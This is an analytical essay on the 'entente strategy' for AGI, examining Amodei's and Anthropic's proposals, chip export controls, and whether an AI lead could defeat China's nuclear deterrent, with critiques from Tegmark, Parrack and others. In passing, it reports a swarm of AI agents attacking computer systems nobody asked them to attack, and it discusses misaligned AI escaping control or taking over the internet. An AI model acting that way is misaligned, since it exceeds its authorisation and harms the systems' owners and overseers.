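# The democratic entente strategy for AGI and its reliance on military superiority

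## What is the entente strategy, and why do nuclear weapons matter to it?

The entente strategy is a plan for a coalition of democracies to develop very advanced artificial intelligence first, use its lead to gain military superiority, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they join on its terms. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, popularized the name in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Other company leaders and national security writers have proposed versions of the same plan. Most proponents see China as the main rival.

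China can already destroy American cities. It has several hundred nuclear warheads and missiles with the range to deliver them, and it would still have them if it lost every race in drones, shipbuilding and cyberweapons. The promise of lasting military superiority may mean superiority in everything short of nuclear war, with China's deterrent intact, much as the United States outclasses Russia today. Or it may mean that AI would let the coalition defeat China's nuclear weapons as well. The second claim is much stronger and needs much more evidence, and the Chinese government would have reason to be frightened if it believed this claim.

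### The plan and its name

In Amodei's version, the coalition secures its supply of advanced chips, scales up its AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This gives it a lead in "powerful AI", the term he prefers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. The coalition uses the lead to achieve "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. The carrot is a share of the technology's benefits for health and growth, offered to countries that support the coalition's effort to promote democracy. Amodei likens this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more countries accept, the holdouts become more isolated, until they too are better off taking the bargain and giving up competition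 with the democracies.

The lead need only be temporary, because Amodei hopes the coalition could turn it into a durable advantage. He presents the whole plan as his "current guess" and calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved. But Russia still had a huge nuclear arsenal after the collapse, so it could have destroyed the United States even during the American dominance of the 1990s.

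An entente is an understanding between states, looser than a formal alliance. The word is most familiar from the Triple Entente of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. In a footnote to his use of the term for AI, Amodei gives "entente strategy" as the title of a forthcoming paper that he says sets out roughly the plan he describes. The paper is from RAND, the American research organisation that did much of the early thinking on nuclear strategy. Within days, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark attacked the strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), writing that both Amodei and RAND called it the "entente", while others in private preferred "hegemony" or "crush China". Tegmark quotes Amodei at length but does not quote RAND, so Amodei's footnote is the only public evidence that RAND used the word.

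No RAND paper with that title seems to have appeared since. The nearest is *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a July report that sketches eight futures. One is titled "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads". Another, "The New '90s", in which centralised development of AGI empowers the United States, sounds much like Amodei's 1991. But the report offers its scenarios as aids to planning, built from a literature review and 26 interviews, and it is unclear whether it grew out of the paper Amodei had in mind. By that September, RAND was using the word "race" in the title of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers commissioned jointly with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania.

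The name is still mostly associated with Amodei, but the idea has spread further. Tegmark counted Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast AGI by about 2027, among the strategy's advocates. In 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has defended its advantage in computing power and sped up democracies' adoption of AI.

Tegmark objects to the race itself because he thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, in which case everyone would lose, including the winner. The nuclear problem is separate and would remain even if the coalition's AI did exactly what its owners asked.

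### How a weaker state holds off a stronger one

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by being able to absorb a nuclear strike and still retaliate with devastating force, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. When two states both have it, neither can attack the other's homeland without risking its own, a condition known as mutual vulnerability.

Nuclear weapons limit what a state can gain from military superiority. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study technology and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained the standard account in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Following the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, Winter-Levy argued that contests between nuclear states depend less on who has the stronger economy or larger army than on who is willing to run the higher risk of escalation. A stronger state can press a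 nuclear-armed one on many issues, but threatening its territory or the survival of its government risks a nuclear response. Winter-Levy gave the example of the United States and Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has limited leverage on the issues Moscow cares about most.

Deterrence of this kind does not prevent rivalry, or even war. States with second-strike capability can still fight through proxies, impose sanctions, hack each other and compete for allies. Much of what the entente strategy proposes could happen while deterrence holds. To overcome deterrence, a state would have to take away its rival's second-strike capability, and Lalwani listed three ways of trying.

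The oldest idea is to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. Attacks on these weapons and their command systems, rather than on cities, are called counterforce, and one that destroyed the whole arsenal would be a "splendid first strike". It would have to find and hit every weapon at nearly the same moment, since any that survived could be used to retaliate.

A second approach is to attack the system that controls the weapons instead of the weapons themselves. This system, called nuclear command and control, consists of the sensors, communications and people that a state relies on to detect an attack and order a launch. If an attacker could disable the radars and satellites, or cut the links between leaders and launch crews, the state might fail to launch missiles that were still intact. States have prepared for this. For example, each British prime minister writes sealed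 letters telling submarine commanders what to do if London has been destroyed, so the submarines could still launch after losing contact with the capital.

The remaining method is missile defence, which intercepts missiles after launch. Stopping a full salvo from a large arsenal would be very hard. Missile defence looks more useful as the last step in a sequence, where a first strike destroys most of the weapons, disrupted communications delay the rest, and interceptors have to stop only a few uncoordinated launches. A claim that AI could defeat a rival's deterrent may rest on any one of the three methods or on a combination.

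### Submarines and trucks

Some nuclear weapons are easy to find. Missile silos don't move and satellites can photograph them, and bomber bases are no better hidden. An attacker therefore knows where to aim, although the defender might launch its silo missiles on warning, before the incoming warheads land.

Submarines, by contrast, are hard to find, and Winter-Levy gave Rodriguez three reasons. First, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Second, seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals almost completely, so searchers have to rely on sound. Only low-frequency sound carries far, and it is distorted by layers in the water and hard to pick out from the noise of shipping. Third, engineers design the boats to be quiet, from the hull coating to the propeller, and nuclear submarines have collided underwater because neither crew knew the other was there. An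 attacker also has to track every submarine at once, because a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads by Winter-Levy's estimate.

That last figure is an upper limit and applies to the largest American submarines. China's current missile submarines carry twelve missiles each, and analysts generally think they are noisier than American ones, so the American case overstates how safe China's submarines are. Even so, twelve missiles would be enough to ruin several cities.

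On land, the attacker has to find mobile launchers, which are heavy trucks that carry missiles and can fire them from the road or from prepared sites. Crews hide these trucks in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. They can also build decoys, which add to the number of targets and make every sighting less certain. Winter-Levy thought AI was more promising here than at sea, because the task is to spot a known shape in more satellite images and intercepted signals than human analysts have time to review. But a launcher located an hour ago may have moved by the time a missile arrives, so the attacker has to track it continuously.

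### How many warheads there are

These estimates for January 2025 come from the 2025 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The stockpile column counts warheads that the armed forces could use, and the total adds retired warheads that await dismantling.

| Country | Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,177 |
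| Russia | 1,718 | 4,309 | 5,459 |
| China | 24 | 600 | 600 |

SIPRI estimated that China's stockpile had been growing by about 100 warheads a year since 2023. If that pace held, it would have reached about 700 by the start of 2026. SIPRI also estimated that China had finished or nearly finished about 350 new silos for long-range missiles. All these figures are estimates, and China publishes none of its own.

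China's number in the first column is tiny because China has traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles. SIPRI thought it might only recently have begun to mount a few in peacetime. If China were attacked by surprise on an ordinary day, it would have far fewer than 600 weapons ready to fire. In a crisis, it would presumably start mounting more warheads.

A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of an enemy's warheads might still not protect the attacker from retaliation. If all 600 Chinese warheads were ready, 30 would survive such a strike. If missile defences then stopped half of those, 15 would land, each probably many times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The same strike against the 3,700 warheads of the American stockpile would leave 185. Winter-Levy and Lalwani judge that a 95 per cent effective first strike would not change the basic stakes. They add that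 no state can rehearse such an attack against the real target, so its leaders would be relying on an untested success rate.

### The disarming claim

The more ambitious reading of the entente strategy depends on the disarming claim, which is that the state with the most advanced AI could destroy, disable or block a rival's nuclear forces well enough to escape serious retaliation. The claim is about whether the leading state could do this, not whether it would, though the ability alone might be enough to extract concessions. What counts as "serious" is partly a matter of judgement, since one leader might accept the loss of a city that another would not, but the arithmetic above shows roughly how demanding even a lax standard is.

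The claim is also narrower than several others often made alongside it. Someone can believe that AI will win conventional wars, or that it will make nuclear crises more dangerous by shortening the time for decisions, without believing that it will disarm a nuclear power. A "decisive advantage" means superiority so great that rivals cannot effectively resist, though people often use the phrase loosely for a large lead. Such superiority over a nuclear power is hard to imagine unless the disarming claim is true.

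Authors treat the disarming claim in four ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Grade | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Asserts that the leader in AI could defeat a rival's nuclear forces | "With a two-year lead we could find and destroy every missile they have." |
| Conditional | Raises it as a possibility without vouching for it | "AI might one day make submarines visible, and then deterrence would be in trouble." |
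| Implied | Leaves nuclear weapons out, but promises something that surviving weapons would prevent | "Whoever gets there first will dictate terms to everyone else." |
| Set aside | Takes nuclear deterrence to survive | "Their missiles will still protect their homeland, but we would win any fight at sea." |

The word "if" doesn't reliably show whether a claim is stated or conditional. In the first example, the author could replace "with a two-year lead" with "if we had a two-year lead" and still be asserting that the leader could disarm its rival. A passage is conditional when the author expresses doubt about the result. "Could" is also ambiguous, because it can mean "would have the power to" or merely "might". Where the context doesn't settle which is meant, the weaker reading is fairer.

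Implied is the grade most open to abuse, because the reader supplies something the author did not write. A passage should get this grade only if it stops making sense when the words "although the rival could still destroy our largest cities" are added. "We will build more ships and drones than anyone else" still makes sense with those words, so it implies no disarming claim, even if the author never mentions nuclear weapons. "We will dictate terms to everyone else" does not, at least if the terms concern anything a nuclear-armed government would risk a war over. Silence is not enough for the last grade either. To set the claim aside, an author has to explicitly accept that deterrence will hold, or limit the promised superiority to fields where deterrence does not matter.

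Each grade applies to a passage, not to an author, because one author may state the claim on one page and set it aside on another. The grades measure only how openly a claim is made, not whether it is true.

Some authors promise that democracies could neutralise China's nuclear arsenal, while others warn that China could neutralise America's if it pulled ahead in AI. Only the warning sounds defensive, but both rest on the same technical premise. If a lead in AI would let China overcome 3,700 American warheads, many of them on very quiet submarines, it is hard to deny that the same lead would let the United States overcome China's arsenal, which is about a sixth of that size.

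## What does the entente strategy propose?

Amodei's plan is to use chips to gain a lead in AI, and that lead to gain military superiority, while making the offer to other countries. Between October 2024 and November 2026, Amodei and Anthropic set out all or part of this plan in at least eight texts. The order of the steps hardly changed, but the purpose they gave for military superiority varied a good deal. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable", but in September he asked the industry to slow down.

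Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. He first gave this definition in 2024 and repeats it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. The system's owner could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and the strategy makes most sense if the phrase is taken almost literally. A government that had such a country, while its rivals had nothing like it, would have an enormous advantage in anything that depends on thinking.

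### Why the plan starts with chips

Amodei made the fullest case for the first step in January 2025. Early that month he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, called for strong export controls in a Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). They wrote that the new administration could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Within weeks the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to some of the best American systems at lower cost. Shares in Nvidia, the American chip designer, fell by about 17 per cent, and the controls looked weaker than their supporters had hoped.

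In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that export controls mattered more than ever. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. Developers also keep finding more efficient methods, which Amodei guessed cut the cost of a given level of ability by a factor of about four each year. Companies use the savings to train smarter models for the same money or more, so total spending keeps rising. He concluded that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and he expected it in 2026 or 2027.

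DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the relevant Nvidia generation, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought smugglers could hide trade on that scale but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. By this reasoning, some chips could get past the export controls without China getting the quantity that mattered.

The export controls did leak. In its May paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic accepted that Chinese labs were not far behind in model quality. It blamed smuggling, Chinese firms' use of computing power in data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It accused Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. In one smuggling case, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers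 to China. That is more than the $1 billion Amodei thought easy to hide, though well short of the $10 billion he thought hard to hide. Foreign data centres are a bigger problem for his argument, because Chinese companies can train models there without smuggling anything. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia.

Anthropic asked the government to close the gaps in its controls, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. It cited a study estimating that stricter rules would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It also cited a projection that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would produce only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total processing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If those figures are roughly right, the first step of the plan is feasible, at least for a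 few years.

### From a lead to military superiority

In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei wrote that if China gets millions of chips, the world will become "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides. He doubted that this would stay balanced, because China could put more of its talent, capital and attention into military applications, and its large industrial base could help it turn equal AI into a commanding lead. If China cannot get the chips, the world will be "unipolar" for a time, with only the United States and its allies having powerful AI. Amodei suggested that their lead might then last, because AI helps to build better AI and the side that starts first improves fastest.

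If a bipolar world with equal AI favours China, as Amodei claims, democracies need a lead in AI just to defend themselves, and anyone who accepts the defensive aim has to accept the pursuit of superiority too. Amodei supports the claim in a couple of sentences. He may be right about manufacturing, since China builds far more ships and drones than the United States does. But the claim implies that manufacturing matters a great deal when the two sides have similar AI, so a lead in AI has to be big enough to outweigh China's manufacturing advantage.

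Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead of China's, and thought that a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible by 2028 if the US government acted. Amodei wrote in a footnote to his January essay that denying China chips could slow it by a few years at most, because after that it would make its own.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published a month after the 2028 paper, Amodei imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture, and similar numbers on weapons research, intelligence and general science. He wrote that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

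A three-year lead is longer than the one Anthropic hoped for in 2028, and close to the most that Amodei thinks chip controls can deliver. He expects progress to speed up, in which case a shorter lead might open the same gap. Still, the Marines illustrate the strategy's best case, and a lead of several months would presumably give a much smaller advantage. Armies often fight with equipment a year or two older than their enemy's without being as outmatched as swordsmen would be against Marines.

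The January essay is more specific about weapons. Amodei wrote that swarms of millions or billions of armed drones controlled by powerful AI might be an "unbeatable army". AI instances working as researchers could improve the drones, speed up their production and make them harder to jam. Other instances could break into almost any computer system or advise leaders on strategy. He was describing what he feared from an autocracy, but the same abilities would give the democracies their superiority.

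In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, complained of "an incomplete link chain" in this kind of argument. He pointed out that a country may have the best model while its rival has more robots or better cyber defences, and that drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and a supply line to the front. This is a fair criticism of the general claim that whoever leads in AI will dominate. It is weaker against powerful AI as Amodei defines it, because millions of tireless engineers should help with factories too. But Amodei's definition allows that the physical world may hold them back, and even ten million AI geniuses assigned to drone manufacture would still have to wait for factories to be built.

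Timing is also in dispute. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese AI, questioned the assumption that transformative AI is about two years away and that the contest will therefore be settled quickly. If the transformation takes ten years, China has time to build its chip industry, and the head start may shrink before it matters much. Amodei replies in another footnote that he would refuse to sell chips to China even on a much longer timeline, since China will try to become self-sufficient anyway and sales would only help it meanwhile. This is an argument for the chip ban, but it doesn't show that the ban would produce lasting superiority.

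### What the superiority is for

Amodei and Anthropic give several purposes, which fall under defence, containment and setting terms. The table paraphrases the main passages.

| Text | Defence | Containment | Setting terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Keep autocracies from conquering, undermining or sabotaging democracies | Isolate the worst adversaries | Decide how powerful AI enters the world |
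| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025 | Prevent Chinese military dominance | None stated | None stated |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | "Match and outclass" autocracies militarily | Contain them and limit their use of AI for repression | Create an international taboo on the worst uses |
| *2028*, May 2026 | Deter aggression and blunt cyberattacks | Leave Chinese AI firms few customers outside a group of autocracies | Write the rules for AI and gain leverage over Beijing |
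| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | Mutual defence among members | "Contain and outcompete" regimes that stay repressive | Set conditions for joining the coalition |

Even the most modest text, Amodei's DeepSeek essay, is ambiguous about whether the United States and its allies should seek dominance or only prevent their rivals from gaining it. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that everyone should benefit from AI and that the goal was to stop authoritarian countries from "gaining military dominance". But in the main text he looked forward to a world where the United States and its allies take a "commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage".

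In other passages Amodei wants to change how autocracies are governed. *Machines of Loving Grace* gives preventing human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries as one reason why democracies should have the upper hand. He hoped that democracies could use superior AI to win an "information war" by opening channels that censors could not block. He imagined every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. By January 2026 he also wanted democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He raised, without quite adopting it, the view that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists.

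The footnote about benefits will do little to reassure a ruler who reads these passages. Amodei does not propose invading anyone, and he describes the fight for freer governments as long and uncertain. But the Chinese Communist Party counts losing power among the worst things that could happen to it, and would probably not see a campaign to undermine its censorship as defensive.

Anthropic took a milder position in May, writing that it hoped for peaceful relations with China and that calling the contest a "race" wrongly suggested a finish line after which one side has won. In its good scenario, the United States has enough leverage to encourage Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. Stronger states often seek such cooperation from weaker ones. The company did not specify which concessions it had in mind, so it is hard to tell how much superiority would be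 enough.

### What other countries get, and what they pay

In 2024, the offer to other countries took up only a sentence or two. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out more detailed terms for members. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, so that a company could meet compatible standards in every member state, and work together against terrorists who use AI. They would also recognise each other's medical approvals more readily, which would bring new drugs to poorer countries sooner.

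Members would promise to defend one another militarily "with AI and from adversaries' AI". They would together ensure they produced enough drones, cyber defences and secure computing power, and they would share intelligence. Military superiority would therefore be a benefit of membership as well as a threat to outsiders. A small democracy with no AI industry would get protection it could not build alone, but would depend on the United States for it.

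In return, members must reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. These include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and an end to government agencies' bulk purchase of citizens' data. He says American law still allows those purchases, so the United States, the coalition's natural leader, does not yet meet the standard. In January he compared democracies' AI weapons to an immune system that could turn on the body, and wrote that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that make them more like their adversaries. He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines".

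Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually. These two positions are hard to reconcile in China's case, because a government that relies on censorship and surveillance could join only by giving up some of the tools it uses to stay in power. The coalition would attach this same condition to both its incentives and its threats, and Beijing seems unlikely to accept it unless staying outside were very damaging.

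Anthropic expects unaligned countries to join mostly through trade. In its good scenario, the global economy runs on American AI, more countries align with the United States because its AI is best, and their business pays for further progress. Chinese companies are left with customers in a small group of autocracies. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a Decoder news article on the June essay, described the result as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The comparison is fair, but the Cold War blocs rarely depended on each other's products as much as the United States and China do now, so the strategy would first have to separate economies that have grown together for decades.

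### Tegmark's objection and the buffer

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argued that the plan would fail before achieving military superiority, because AGI would come before the means to control it. Owners could not use a system that outthinks them and ignores their orders as a weapon against a rival. If the United States fights China in an AGI race, he wrote, "the only winners will be machines". He called this a suicide race, as opposed to an arms race, in which the winner at least ends up better off than the loser.

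Tegmark's alternative was to build AI tools and hold off on AGI until someone can show that it would stay under control. Governments would set safety standards that AI products must meet, as they do for medicines. He expected China to want much the same, since its ruling party cares so much about control that it has little reason to create something it cannot command. He thought America should choose this out of self-interest, whatever one thinks of China.

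Amodei shares some of the worry. He wrote in January 2026 that AI models are unpredictable and hard to control, and that misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, is a real risk. But he disagrees with Tegmark about how likely misalignment is and whether AI development can be stopped. He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Tegmark later described a camp within AI safety whose members believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that their own side should therefore build it. Amodei, who thinks powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the invention of the transistor, fits the description well.

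He argues that a lead reduces the danger of racing by giving democracies time. When ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, asked him in February 2025 how he could warn about races and also favour export controls, he replied that the two "aren't really opposed". He was most worried about a race between equals. According to the January 2026 essay, chip controls slow the autocracies down, which gives democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully. Anthropic added that in a close race companies would feel pressure to skip safety work, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

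This is a serious reply, but its main weakness is that time spent on safety uses up the lead. If the democracies spend all of a 12-month lead on extra care, they reach powerful AI at the same time as China and have no superiority left. Amodei knows this and wants them to keep enough of the lead to "comfortably beat the autocracies", which leaves only part of it for safety. The lead also does nothing about competition among American companies, which may worry them more than DeepSeek does. Amodei wanted common legal rules to address that competition, but admitted that policymakers in Washington had mostly rejected even his modest proposals.

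Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how hard AI is to control. If another year or two of research would make powerful AI reasonably safe, Amodei has a good case for getting ahead and using the lead to do that research. If the problem needs decades, chip controls could not produce a long enough lead, and Tegmark's conclusion follows even if Amodei is right about China.

### What the call to slow down changed

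In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) moved some way towards his critics after two developments changed his mind. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the pace had been drastically faster since the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with equally bad aims might take over much of the internet.

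He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

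Companies would keep training models, but he wanted them to take enough time to make each one safe. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

This changed the role of the autocracies in the plan. In 2024, Amodei offered them a bargain in which they would give up competing with democracies. Now he was asking governments to seek agreement with them while the competition continued. The change was partial, since Anthropic had supported safety talks with Chinese experts in May and had also argued that the talks would go best if the United States had a large lead.

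Amodei kept the rest of the strategy. He wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If democracies slowed by more than their lead, he argued, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, and even if those projects kept control of their AI, China could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. He therefore wanted to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop unauthorised distillation and improve security at AI companies. In November, Amodei (2026) confirmed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he wanted international coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He welcomed a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents. He still rejected a general pause because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

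Amodei wants a year or two, but in May Anthropic put the American lead at a matter of months. The democracies therefore cannot get that much time just by slowing down themselves. Either chip controls must hold China back further or China must slow down too. This may be why his plan includes both the controls and the talks, although the controls could easily spoil the talks. The legislation he outlined in November would have companies wait only perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would fit within a lead of several months.

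In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), the journalist Alex Shultz accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it. He objected that Amodei had implied, without evidence, that people in China do not care about losing control of AI, and had credited American companies with "carefully preventing" risks that had just caused a string of incidents. The second complaint is hard to answer. On the first, Anthropic had offered some evidence in May. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and a US government test had found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for American models. But these figures mainly concern people misusing AI, so they are weak evidence about whether Chinese labs would lose control of it.

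Shultz also called distillation a commercial concern that Amodei was presenting as a threat to national security. It is probably both, since Anthropic would profit from a ban on copying its models and the copies would be useful to China's military.

Bauschard argues that Amodei is inconsistent because he warns that AI may escape human control, then discusses China as if AI will obey whichever state owns it. This is slightly unfair, since Amodei does allow that Chinese projects might lose control. But American projects might too, and a lead that ends in an uncontrolled American AI would not help the democracies.

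### Can the United States afford it?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, took the safety case for slowing down for granted and asked only how much it would set the US back in its rivalry with China. By pacing, he meant running AI research below full speed, for example by capping the computing power that labs use for it, while continuing to put AI to work everywhere else.

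He answered that it seems feasible, because the American advantage lies mainly in computing power. The United States leads by a few months in research and by several years in computing power, where its advantage is about nine to one. Anthropic had cited a similar ratio, eleven to one, for a future with tighter controls.

A single leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, presumably because more companies share the American total. Parrack estimated that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain is smaller than 3.5 because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. His figures fit a rule of thumb that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. By that rule, the American lab could use only twice the Chinese lab's computing power for research and still work about 1.4 times as fast, so its lead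 would keep growing while the rest of its chips did safety and security work.

The chips left over after research are also an advantage. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power, the United States has 9, and China spends half a unit on research. If the United States matches that half unit, it has 8.5 units left to run AI in the economy and the armed forces, while China has 0.5, which gives Parrack's ratio of 17 to 1. This counts the American research effort only once. If four American labs each matched China's half unit, the ratio would fall to 14 to 1. Even if both countries had equally good AI, the United States could field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

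Parrack added two reasons why haste may not help. First, OpenAI had lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might be nearly as fast overall. Second, a lead is of little use if a rival can steal it, and American labs were not on course to protect themselves from a determined state. Slowing down would give them time to improve their security before they had more to lose.

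He raised three objections to his own argument. China could pool its computing power in one national project while American companies stayed divided, which would shrink or reverse the advantage of any single American lab. Export controls might fail. Or the United States might accidentally slow too much and let China pass it. I think the second is the most important for the entente strategy, because the nine-to-one ratio depends partly on controls that Anthropic itself described as full of holes. The third depends on how well American labs can estimate China's research spending. They would need a rough figure in order to spend twice as much, and Chinese labs have every reason to hide it.

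If Parrack is right, the democracies could take more of the care that Amodei wants without giving up their advantage. In Parrack's cautious scenario, both sides have much the same AI and the Americans have more of it, so their advantage would differ from that of marines over swordsmen, which comes from better weapons.

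## Who says outright that the leader could disarm a nuclear rival?

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner says outright that the leader could disarm a nuclear rival. The chapter seems to be the fullest version of this claim that any advocate of racing has published. Aschenbrenner had recently worked at OpenAI, on the team studying how to control AI smarter than people. He released the essay on 4 June 2024, four months before Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

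Ivanka Trump publicly recommended Aschenbrenner's essay. Pimpale observed in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that a lot of AI policy work now assumes a big enough lead in AI would let one side overpower all others, and gave Aschenbrenner much of the credit.

### From automated scientists to disarmed rivals

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, differs from other military technology because nothing could make up for a lack of it. A country that falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can compensate elsewhere.

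He expects AI companies to automate their own researchers first. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel from the same month, he said that 100 million automated researchers might do a decade of AI research in a year, and that superintelligence could follow within a year or two. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then work on weapons, among other things, and a century of military progress would take less than a decade. He asks readers to imagine the twentieth century at that speed, with an army going from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons soon after.

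The argument also depends on production. Once AI can control robots well, robot factories can multiply, and Aschenbrenner thinks the economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. The leader could then build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He concludes that armies without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years, even without "godlike" inventions.

The Chinese government could believe all of this and still count on its nuclear missiles to keep an attacker away. Aschenbrenner turns to those next, under the heading "The military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He names four means:

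- Better sensors and analysis could locate even the quietest current submarines, and mobile missile launchers too.
- Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines, find the nuclear forces, sabotage them and "decapitate" them, which in nuclear strategy usually means killing the leaders who would order a launch.
- Missile defences could improve a great deal, and robot factories could supply thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.
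- Technologies that nobody has thought of yet might do the job more directly, for example by deactivating all the weapons remotely.

The list covers all three approaches that Lalwani described to Rodriguez: destroying the weapons, disrupting command and control, and intercepting whatever gets launched. It is one paragraph long, and Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how a mouse-sized drone would reach a submarine on patrol. The word "current" also matters, because a rival two years behind would have powerful AI of its own and could use it to build quieter submarines or more of them.

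### How firmly he puts it

Aschenbrenner's confidence varies from sentence to sentence.

| His words | What they apply to | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| "would be decisive" | The advantage over nuclear deterrents, in the heading | Firm |
| "it seems likely" | Whether the leader could destroy a rival's deterrent pre-emptively | Probable |
| "could" | Most of the means in the list | Possible |
| "would simply be no contest" | The outcome | Firm |
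| "would mean complete dominance" | A lead of a couple of years | Firm |
| "it's plausible" | Whether a lead of months could be decisive | Possible |

His heading is confident, and by the conclusion he has dropped his hedges. A few paragraphs earlier he admits that nobody knows the limits of science and that many frictions could slow things down. He doesn't return to this when he gets to nuclear weapons, where frictions would matter most because a single submarine that the sensors miss could destroy several cities.

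Even so, he states the claim directly, without making it conditional. "It seems likely" means he thinks the leader probably could disarm a rival. He also means something close to complete success, because he says the leader could obliterate a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties".

In the interview he told Patel that a couple of years' lead would bring an advantage that "even preempts nukes", and he talked about finding stealth submarines as though it were straightforward. Later he admitted to "some uncertainty" about how easy a decisive advantage would be, but he was "pretty confident" of one if the leader had superintelligence, two years and the robots. The essay's line about complete dominance mentions only the lead, but the robots may be the slowest of the three to arrive, since someone has to build them.

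### Two years or a few months

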